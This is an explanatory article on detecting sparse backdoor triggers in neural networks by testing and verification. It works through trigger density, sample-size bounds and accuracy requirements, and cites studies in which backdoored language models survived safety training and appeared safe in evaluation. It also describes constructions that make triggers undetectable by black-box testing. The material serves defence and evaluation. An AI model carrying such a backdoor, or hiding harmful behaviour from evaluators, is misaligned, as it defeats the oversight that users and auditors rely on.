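# Neural Network Verification for Detecting Sparse Backdoor Triggers

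## What is a sparse backdoor trigger?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern or meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. A backdoored network behaves like a clean one on all other inputs. A trigger is sparse if it occurs so rarely in ordinary inputs that no practical number of random tests is likely to include it. Neural network verification means establishing, by proof or calculation, that a network has a stated property. The buyer of a network might want to verify that it has no backdoor, but sparse triggers make this hard because a network with a sparse trigger and a network without one give the same answers in almost every test.

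### Networks and backdoors

A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are mostly right. The weights then stay fixed, so *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) can treat a classifier of handwritten digits as a fixed function from 784 pixel values to ten scores. A language model is the same kind of function, but its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its scores rank the candidates for the next token.

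Pham and Sun illustrate a backdoor with a small white square in the top-left corner of a digit image. Stamping the image means replacing the pixels in that corner with the square and leaving the rest unchanged. A backdoored classifier labels an unstamped seven correctly but gives a stamped seven the label the attacker chose.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a digit classifier using two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. They tested the single pixel on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly below it, so a customer who tested such a network on held-out clean images would have accepted it. On images with the trigger, the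 networks gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time. They also built street-sign detectors that read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a trigger about the size of a Post-it note.

Gu and colleagues define a trigger as any property of the input that the attacker picks, so it need not be a patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that work only on images of one class, only at one place in the image, or only in one colour. TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and used "trojan" to mean a backdoor. An input-agnostic trigger is a fixed pattern, such as the white square, that works on most inputs to which an attacker adds it, so a pattern that works only on images of one class is not input-agnostic.

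### Backdoors in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is one of two studies that have made backdoors a practical concern for large language models. It trained language models with deliberate backdoors, then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad answers). Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour.

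The second study concerns how little training data an attacker needs to control. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make it output gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

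In further experiments, Souly and colleagues found that success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German and for one that made a model comply with harmful requests. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic's summary cautions that the pattern may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviour. In both studies the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so neither is evidence that anyone has done this to a deployed model. The studies do show that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, and that the usual clean-up after training can leave it in place.

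### Attack success rate and trigger density

Two numbers describe a trigger, and they measure different things. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the attacker's target output. The trigger density, written *p*, is the probability that an input activates the backdoor when nobody has added anything to it:

*p* = Pr[*x* activates the backdoor], for *x* drawn at random from a stated distribution *D*.

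In the digit experiment, the success rate was above 99.9% and the observed density on clean images was zero. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom-right corner is always dark in the clean images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. An attacker wants both a high success rate, which makes the backdoor useful, and a low density, which keeps the backdoor from showing up in test results.

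A trigger's density depends on the input distribution. If the trigger is one corner pixel at the brightest of 256 levels, clean digit images never contain it, but about one in 256 images of random noise does. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, therefore defines the trigger probability twice, once for evaluation inputs and once for deployment inputs. In one of the paper's examples, snow may be rare in a self-driving car's test data, yet an owner in a snowy region encounters it on nearly every trip. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can put it in every input they send, which makes *p* equal to 1 on those inputs, however small it was in testing.

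### Rare, not small

For verification, a trigger is sparse if few inputs contain it, regardless of how much of the input it changes. In much of machine learning, by contrast, a sparse change is one that affects few pixels or tokens. The bright pixel is as small as an image trigger can be, but random noise still produces it once in 256 images. The TrojAI teams used "instagram" triggers, colour filters that change every pixel of an image, for instance by giving it a sepia tone. A collection of unfiltered photographs may contain no images with such a trigger.

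For text triggers, Reese and colleagues found that random words were more specific than common phrases but easier for a reader to notice. Common phrases went unnoticed but also fired when a user typed them innocently. A long everyday phrase can therefore be less noticeable than one strange word, even though its density is higher.

### A three-token passphrase

A simple example shows how small *p* can get. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a backdoor that activates only if three particular tokens, a passphrase, stand in three particular positions of the prompt. Let *D* be the distribution in which every token of the prompt comes independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. Each position then holds the right token with probability 1/50,000, and the three probabilities multiply:

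*p* = 1/50,000³ = 1/(1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The passphrase would probably not appear even once in a trillion random prompts. This set-up is artificial, but it is close to one that researchers use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and input distributions that draw each token independently. If those distributions had been uniform over the whole vocabulary, which they were not, the same passphrase would have had a density of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵.

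The value of *p* depends on every assumption in the example. If the passphrase worked anywhere in a 1,000-token prompt, it could start at 998 positions, and *p* would rise to about 8 × 10⁻¹². The calculation fails on natural text because words in real sentences depend on one another. Three tokens that form a stock phrase would appear with a probability far above 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, while three that do not normally occur together might have a lower one.

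Assuming that only an exact match sets off the backdoor may favour the attacker most. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time. If any one of the passphrase's tokens in the right place also worked half the time, *p* would be roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is high enough for ordinary testing to find the backdoor. Other models in the experiment responded less often to partial triggers. Souly and colleagues tested triggers that looked similar to the real one and found that these rarely set off their language-switching backdoor. How closely an input must match the trigger seems to vary from model to model, so a verifier cannot assume that a partial match will work.

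### What a verifier can see

What a verifier can do depends on its access to the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, the verifier can only choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, it can read the architecture and all the weights, so it can compute every intermediate value inside the network. Grey-box access is between the two and gives a partial view, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens. The paper categorizes access to training data and documentation separately, so a verifier with full white-box access may still have no information about how the network was made.

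Black-box access also lets an evaluator choose its inputs. Srivastava distinguishes a passive evaluator, who draws random inputs from a fixed distribution, from an adaptive one, who picks each new input based on the network's earlier outputs. The 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance applies to a passive evaluator. An adaptive evaluator may do better if the network's outputs contain some information about where the trigger lies.

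### Testing, scanning and verification

"Checking a model for backdoors" can mean testing, scanning or verification. Testing means running the network on a sample of inputs and examining the outputs. Scanning means searching for a trigger or for traces of one. Two kinds of scanner emerged in the TrojAI programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network, while trigger inversion reconstructs a working trigger by searching for an input pattern that forces a target output. Verification aims to establish a stated property, either of all inputs in some set or of a probability.

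A working trigger is conclusive however it is found. Testing, scanning and verification differ in what they show when they find no trigger. A million clean tests are evidence only about inputs like those tested, and a scan that finds nothing is evidence only about triggers the scanner was able to find. Only verification is meant to show that the stated property holds. A verifier is sound if it never declares a network safe when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

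Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker notion of completeness, which requires only that the verifier confirm every true property. They point out that a heuristic search for bad inputs meets this standard if the user treats every failed search as "safe", because the search finds nothing when there are no bad inputs. This procedure is unsound because it also answers "safe" when the search misses a bad input, which is the main concern with a sparse trigger.

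### Two properties to verify

Nobody can check the claim "this network has no backdoor" as stated, because it refers to what somebody did to the network in the past. Researchers replace it with statements about the function the network computes, and two of these matter most for sparse triggers.

One is that the bad output has probability below a threshold. Wu and Hilton give the general form. Fix an input distribution *D* and a yes-or-no test *C* that recognises the bad output of the model *M*. The property is then

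Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1] < *τ*, for *x* drawn from *D*,

where *τ* is the threshold. The verifier needs no idea of what the trigger looks like, but it does need a description of the bad output. If the passphrase always produces that output, the probability on the left is at least *p*. It may be larger, since the model can also produce the bad output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

The other property is that no single pattern forces the target output on most inputs. Pham and Sun fix the shape of the trigger and a success rate *θ*, for example 0.9. The property holds if there is no pattern *s* of that shape, no position for it and no target label *t* such that

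Pr[the network outputs *t* on *x* stamped with *s*] ≥ *θ*.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies a stricter kind of trigger, a pattern that forces the target label on every allowed input. Ruling out such triggers gives a weaker assurance, because a pattern that works on 99.9% of inputs could still exist.

Neither property implies the other. A model with the passphrase backdoor satisfies the first at a threshold of one in a billion but violates the second, because the three tokens work on any prompt. A model that swears in response to one random prompt in a hundred, for reasons that differ from prompt to prompt, violates the first at that threshold but may well satisfy the second. The second property does not depend on *p*, so it covers triggers however rare they are. However, a model can satisfy it and still have a trigger that works only on certain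 inputs. For example, a pattern that works only on images of one digit affects about a tenth of all digit images, far below a success rate of 0.9.

A violation of the second property does not prove tampering either. Pham and Sun generated working triggers for some supposedly benign networks, and Reese and colleagues report "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that networks learn from misleading regularities in untampered training data. A verifier for the second property would have to reject those networks as well.

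## How many tests does it take to hit a sparse trigger?

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to test the network on random inputs. With a trigger density of *p*, a single test misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent these probabilities multiply, so *m* tests all miss with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵐ.

A tester who accepts a miss probability of *h* therefore needs at least ln *h* / ln(1 − *p*) tests. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives

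*m* ≈ ln(1/*h*) / *p*.

For a 95% chance of a hit, *h* is 0.05 and ln(1/*h*) is about 3, so the tester needs roughly 3/*p* tests. Raising the chance to 99% takes about 50% more tests. A trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

| Trigger density *p* | Average wait for the first hit | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 461 |
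| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ (the three-token passphrase) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Running three million tests is a lot of work but feasible. Finding the passphrase would take almost twelve years at a million prompts a second. These figures also assume that the tester recognises every bad output, which is easy for gibberish and harder for subtly insecure code. A checker that catches only half of the bad outputs doubles the number of tests needed.

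Some planted triggers are common enough for testing to find. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes language-model agents with a backdoor that makes them leak data through their tools. The triggers were combinations of one to five words. The researchers sent the models 5,000 general-purpose queries and counted how often the backdoor fired. One-word triggers set it off on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model, and five-word triggers on about 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, a tester who checked for leaked data would probably find the backdoor within 3,000 ordinary queries.

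### What a clean run rules out

If *m* tests all come back clean, the 95% upper confidence limit on the density *p* is about 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)ᵐ = 0.05 for *p*. If the density were higher, all *m* tests would come back clean less than 5% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. A clean run on 520 prompts puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful outputs. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to one in 701. Even a million clean tests would only put *p* below 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the passphrase's density is 375 million times smaller than that.

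By the same arithmetic, after *m* clean tests a buyer should multiply the odds that the model has a backdoor of density *p* by (1 − *p*)ᵐ. After a million clean tests, the odds of a one-in-a-million trigger fall to 37% of what they were, while the odds of the passphrase backdoor fall by less than one part in a hundred million.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a backdoor that responds to prompts written with an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers let the backdoored model generate 512 short texts with no prompt, hoping that some would resemble the trigger. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor. By the rule of three, no hits in 512 draws means only that, at 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.6% of such texts contain the trigger.

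All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't. Many are rewordings of one another, and a model tends to respond to these in the same way. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the benchmark gives only as much information as an independent sample 29% of its size. By this rough correction, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the limit on the rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

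### When deployment differs from testing

The rule of three bounds the trigger's density only under the distribution from which the tests were drawn. Srivastava proves how wrong an estimate of deployment risk can be when the trigger is more common in deployment than in testing. Let *p* be the density in testing and *p′* the density in deployment (Srivastava writes *ε* and *δ*). Let *L* be the average extra harm the model does when the backdoor fires, on a scale from 0 to 1.

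The proof compares two models. One is safe. The other gives the same outputs as the safe model on every input without the trigger and harmful outputs on inputs with it, so its risk in deployment is higher by at least *p′L*. Somebody tosses a coin and hands one of the two models to an evaluator, who runs *m* random tests and then has to put a number on the deployment risk. With probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ or more, no test contains the trigger, and the outputs are exactly those the other model would have given. Whatever number the evaluator chooses, the error for the safe model and the error for the unsafe one add up to at least *p′L*, so their average is at least half of that. Srivastava's proof takes a slightly looser route and arrives at a worst-case expected error of at least

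(*p′L*/4)(1 − *p*)ᵐ.

If an attacker puts a one-in-a-million trigger into every deployment input (*p′* = 1) and the backdoor always does maximum harm (*L* = 1), the expected error after 100,000 tests is at least 0.23 out of a maximum of 1. Three million tests lower the bound to about 0.012.

A large *p′* doesn't require an attacker, as the example of the self-driving car in snow showed. Kaur similarly concludes, without using estimation theory, that a clean test puts no limit on harm in deployment if the model does harm only on inputs that almost never appear in testing but almost always appear in deployment. To apply a test result to deployment, an evaluator has to assume some link between the test and deployment distributions.

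Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks.

The assumption most open to question is that the two models behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. If the backdoor changes the model's outputs on other inputs even slightly, an evaluator could detect it without ever hitting the trigger. Srivastava's extension for partial leakage lets the backdoor change outputs only partially when the trigger is present, but it still requires identical outputs when the trigger is absent.

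### Choosing the queries

Choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random saves little by itself. For the passphrase, an evaluator could avoid repeats by trying all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations in order. A 95% chance of a hit would then take about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ queries, about a third of what random testing takes.

An evaluator can save more queries only if a miss gives some information about where the trigger set lies. Srivastava constructs trigger sets for which a miss gives none. A hash function chosen at random assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger set consists of the inputs whose numbers are below *p*. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of any *m* different inputs are independent, so earlier answers contain no information about the next input. Each new query hits the trigger set with probability *p*, however the evaluator picks it, and the probability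 of at least one hit in *m* queries is at most *mp*. If the trigger set has a density of 10⁻¹², a billion queries have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it.

The resulting bound on the error is much weaker than the one for random testing:

(*pL*/4)(1 − *mp*).

This bound contains *p* where the earlier bound has *p′*. The hash function spreads the trigger set evenly over all inputs, so its expected density is *p* under any deployment distribution fixed in advance. With a one-in-a-million trigger, the expected extra risk is at most one in a million, so an evaluator who always reported "no extra risk" would be off by at most that much on average. The theorem shows that the evaluator will probably not find the trigger, but it doesn't show that a large risk stays hidden.

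A hidden risk can be large only if somebody knows where the triggers are. Srivastava builds such a risk from a trapdoor function *f*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair of *n*-bit strings, and the backdoor fires if applying *f* to the second string gives the first. A random pair meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so random testing almost never finds a trigger. An attacker with the key can compute a matching second string for any first string, so *p′* = 1.

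But the evaluator must not be able to compute *f*. If it could, it would pick any second string, work out the first and set off the backdoor on its first query. Srivastava assumes that *f* stays hidden inside the model, so the theorem doesn't apply to an evaluator that can extract *f* from the weights. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that digital signatures can hide a backdoor in any class of model from every efficient black-box test, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026).

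A secret can be much simpler than this, as with the passphrase. If the attacker picks three tokens at random and only an exact match activates the backdoor, each wrong guess rules out just one combination. The chance of a hit in *m* queries is at most *mp*, as for the hash function, and the attacker can still use the passphrase in every prompt.

Hash-based triggers are a worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary trained models contain them. The explicit construction uses *m* random coefficients, so a trigger set built to withstand a billion queries needs a billion coefficients, about as many as a small language model has weights. Many practical defences look for structure that such a trigger set lacks. Some need inputs with the trigger to form a cluster inside the network, and others need the output to respond to small changes in the input.

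### When a wrong guess helps

Suppose the model's output changed visibly whenever any one of the three passphrase tokens was in its correct position. The evaluator could then find each token separately by trying up to 50,000 tokens in each position, which would take at most 150,000 queries instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴. The density *p* is the same in both cases, so *p* alone can't determine how hard a trigger is to find.

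The attack success rate doesn't determine the number of tests either. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) proves this with two families of backdoored image classifiers, called FAST and SLOW. Each family has *H* models and a list of *H* candidate triggers, and each model responds to exactly one candidate. The evaluator is given one model and knows which family it comes from and how every model in that family would respond to every candidate, but doesn't know which of the models it is. A query stamps a candidate on a fixed image and returns the predicted label. The evaluator has to name a working trigger with certainty, using as few queries as possible in the worst case.

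Every candidate has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families. For each candidate, both families also have the same number of models that return each label. The families differ only in which models return which wrong label.

With *H* = 24, each family has 16 core models and 8 auxiliary ones. In the FAST family, certain candidates split the core models into two groups of eight according to one binary digit of the model's number, with one group returning label 1 and the other label 2. Four such queries reveal all four digits, which identifies the model and its trigger. In the SLOW family, the same candidates also split the core models into two groups of eight, but each query separates at most one of the first eight core models from the other seven. In the worst case, the evaluator eliminates these models one at a time until one remains, which takes seven queries.

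If a query reveals only whether the output was the target label, the wrong labels no longer help. Each wrong guess rules out one model, so both families need 23 queries. This is the passphrase problem on a small scale, with 1/*H* in place of *p*. Accepting a 5% chance of failure reduces the number of queries by one.

The three numbers grow at very different rates. With *H* models, the FAST family needs log₂(2*H*/3) queries, the SLOW family *H*/3 − 1 and target-or-not answers *H* − 1 (from *H* = 12 upwards). For about 1.57 million models, these are 20 queries, 524,287 queries and one fewer than the number of models. The gap remains in a variant where neighbouring models share triggers, so it doesn't arise only because each model has a unique trigger. In that variant, the three numbers for *H* = 24 are 3, 4 and 11.

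Hwang and Seok then checked that trained networks can behave in this way, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The triggers were 4 × 4 patterns of pixels in the bottom-right corner. For family sizes of 12, 24 and 48, they trained a separate classifier for every model in each family, 168 in all. They stamped every candidate trigger on one fixed image, and all 6,048 predicted labels matched the theory. On 9,000 test images, only the intended trigger reached a 90% success rate in each classifier, and its success rate was never below 99.9%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the network they all started from.

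The check shows that networks can have these response patterns, so the theoretical query counts apply exactly to those networks. It isn't evidence that backdoors found in practice resemble either family, because the researchers trained the networks to return the prescribed wrong labels. A real evaluator would also lack the table of every possible model's responses.

Kaur's analysis suggests that evaluators can weigh a failed search by measuring how often the same search reports a trigger in models with known backdoors and in clean ones. In Kaur's illustrative case, the search reports a trigger in 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, so a failed search divides the odds of a backdoor by nine. About 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful response would give equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. However, a search in which each query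 depends on the last counts as one trial, even if it runs to a hundred queries, and counting those queries as independent tests will greatly overstate the result.

### Near misses in trained models

The lower bounds are most relevant to triggers that require an exact match, and many trained backdoors don't require one. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token, the vertical bar, could set off the backdoor. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so ordinary inputs might well activate that backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that image patterns quite unlike the planted trigger could activate the same backdoor more than 90% of the time. They found these patterns by optimisation, so random testing might still miss them, but an evaluator could activate the backdoor without finding the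 exact trigger.

Hwang and Seok ran a search for triggers on classifiers with a BadNets-style backdoor. A candidate trigger was any set of white pixels in an 8 × 8 region, which allows 2⁶⁴ patterns. The search tried about 340 candidates, at 96 queries each, and found a working trigger in 87% to 89% of trials. Each search began with 16 random patterns, and in 11% of trials at least one of these already worked, which is what would happen if about 0.7% of random patterns worked. At that density, 340 random draws would succeed about nine times in ten, if all the classifiers were alike. The search may therefore have succeeded mainly because working patterns were common, rather than because it chose its candidates well.

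An attacker can reduce the number of near misses that activate a backdoor by training the network on altered versions of the trigger with the correct labels. Hwang and Seok ran the same search on two other kinds of backdoor trained this way. It succeeded in about 8% of trials against GRASP and failed in every trial against BELT+, whose additional training data consisted of 3,000 images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing. They had developed the search on these same classifiers, so the rates may not carry over to others.

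## How accurate must a verification method be?

A verifier could learn about a trigger without finding it, by calculating the density *p* from the weights or proving that *p* lies below some limit. To be conclusive, the result must have a far smaller error than most measurements of neural networks, where an answer within a percentage point is usually good enough.

### Telling zero from *p*

Take a method that estimates the probability of the bad output and is never more than *a* away from the true value, so that *a* is its largest additive error. For a clean network that never produces the bad output, the true value is 0 and the estimate can be as high as *a*. For a backdoored network the true value is *p* and the estimate can be as low as *p* − *a*. The two ranges stay apart only if *a* is smaller than *p* − *a*, which means

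*a* < *p*/2.

With a larger error, the method could return *p*/2 for both networks, and nobody could tell from that answer which one it had examined. The proof of Srivastava's bound on random testing uses the same midpoint.

The three-token passphrase has a density of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a method needs an additive error below 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to detect it. Even an error of one in a billion is 125,000 times the passphrase's density.

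### Relative error

A method that ignores the network and always returns zero has an additive error of only 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the passphrase model. Researchers who simulate rare engineering failures avoid this problem by dividing the error by *p*. An answer of zero then has a relative error of 100%, however small *p* is. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that such an answer counts as a substantial error on this measure.

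A probability estimate doesn't need high relative accuracy to be useful. If an estimate is always within a factor of ten of the truth, it can separate any two probabilities that differ by more than a factor of 100. It could distinguish 10⁻¹⁵ from 10⁻¹², for example, although both are far too small to measure by testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model which behaves well in training but would deliberately cause harm later should have a much higher probability of catastrophic output than a benign model, so a rough estimate could tell them apart.

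The argument fails if benign models also appear to produce the bad output fairly often. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this problem for an imperfect "catastrophe detector", the program that judges whether an output would cause serious harm. If the detector wrongly flags one output in a billion from a clean model, a backdoor of density 10⁻¹² raises the rate by only a thousandth. The relative error would then have to be below about 0.05%. The additive error must still be below *p*/2, because the two models' rates still differ by *p*.

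Wu and Hilton built relative accuracy into the score they used to compare estimation methods. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The ratio-based penalty is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. For example, if the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰ and the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the squared error is about 10⁻²⁰, which looks excellent, but the ratio-based penalty is about 206. The penalty is also larger for underestimates, which suits safety work. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high.

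In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small sets of queries to predict how likely a model would be to give a harmful answer to the worst query in a much larger set. Their main method was off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. A method with that much error would be unacceptable for most measurements, but it could still distinguish probabilities that are many powers of ten apart.

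### What accuracy costs when it comes from sampling

Random sampling can reach any accuracy, given enough samples. How many it needs depends on what the tester wants to know.

For a quantity between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known, the usual guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses. The probability that the average of *m* independent samples is off by more than *a* is at most 2exp(−2*ma*²). For 95% confidence, this gives

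*m* ≈ 1.84/*a*².

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. If *a* has to be half of *p*, the number of samples grows with 1/*p*².

This guarantee is much too cautious for rare events because it allows for outputs that vary a lot from sample to sample. A yes-or-no event with a small probability *p* has a variance of only *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard error of the observed rate, divided by *p*, is

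√((1 − *p*)/(*pm*)).

Estimating a probability *p* to within a relative error *r* by plain sampling takes *m* ≈ 1/(*pr*²) samples. For an error of 10%, that is about 100/*p*, which agrees with the rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) that a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁸ samples. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that the growth with 1/*p* is inherent to plain sampling, so a tighter proof would not remove it.

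| Trigger density *p* | Samples for a 95% chance of one hit | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% | Samples for *a* = *p*/2 by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 7.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 7.4 × 10¹² |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ (the passphrase) | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

If clean networks never produce the bad output, the tester can stop at the first hit, which shows that *p* is above zero. At a million prompts a second, a first hit is likely within twelve years, while measuring the passphrase's density to within 10% would take about 400 years.

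The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets one of the few explicit accuracy targets in AI safety, which is to estimate a network's output at least as accurately as random sampling does. The estimator uses the network's weights and an explanation of its structure, and may take as much computing time as 1/*ε*² random runs of the network. Its squared error, averaged over randomly chosen contexts, must be at most *ε*² times the variance of the output, which is the error those runs would have given.

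For a sparse trigger, this requirement is weak at any practical computing budget. With computing time equal to a million runs, *ε* is 0.001, and the permitted error for the passphrase model is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, or 11,000 times *p*. An estimator that always returned zero would meet the target until the budget exceeded 1/*p*, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴ runs. The target applies to every value of *ε*, so this estimator eventually fails, but only at impractical budgets. The Alignment Research Center treats matching sampling as a minimum and expects an estimator that achieves it everywhere to do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. Detecting a sparse trigger would depend on that improvement.

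### Why average measures miss a trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one trigger input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. If a clean and a backdoored network differ only on inputs with the trigger, and those make up a share *p* of all inputs, the networks' accuracies differ by at most *p*.

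Accuracy tests are much too coarse to show such a difference. If a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.95 × 0.05/10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. A one-in-a-million trigger changes the accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to that size would take about 48 billion images. A buyer who had a clean copy of the network could compare the two image by image, which removes most of this noise, but would expect only 0.01 disagreements in 10,000 images.

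An explanation of how a network works can have the same weakness if it is judged by average loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. If a language model has an average loss of 3 per prediction, and a backdoor with a density of one in a million raises the loss to 20 whenever it fires, the backdoor contributes about 0.00002 to the average. An explanation could omit the backdoor and still account for more than 99.999% of the loss.

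The Alignment Research Center describes this difficulty for sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Sparse autoencoders usually learn these features from sampled inputs. If the sample includes no catastrophic inputs, they may never learn the features that matter for them. Calculating the loss over the whole input distribution, instead of sampling from it, would include the rare inputs but give them almost no weight. A feature for "lethality" could be very informative about catastrophes and nearly useless for describing typical inputs, so an autoencoder trained this way might still leave it out. When the Center wrote this, what to use instead of average loss was an open question.

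Two models with the same average score can have different rates of rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When they took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered harmfully on 1.6% of requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The rare failures in this experiment were unlucky responses to ordinary requests and did not involve a planted trigger.

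### A target for accidental activation

The accuracy a verifier needs depends on how many inputs the network will receive. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one bad output in *n* queries as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that query *i* produces one. If every query has the same small probability *p*, this is roughly *np*. A company that expects a billion ordinary inputs and accepts a 1% chance of any activation therefore needs

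*p* ≤ 0.01/10⁹ = 10⁻¹¹.

The limit is still safe if the inputs depend on one another, because the chance of at least one activation can never exceed *np*.

Angell and colleagues note that people send popular language models billions of queries every day, so a billion inputs is not many for such a model. At two billion a day, a year's use would lower the limit on *p* to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming a limit by random testing would take more queries than deployment itself. By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 × 10¹¹ clean tests to put *p* below 10⁻¹¹, which is 300 tests for each of the billion inputs in deployment. With a 1% tolerance, this ratio is the same for any number of inputs.

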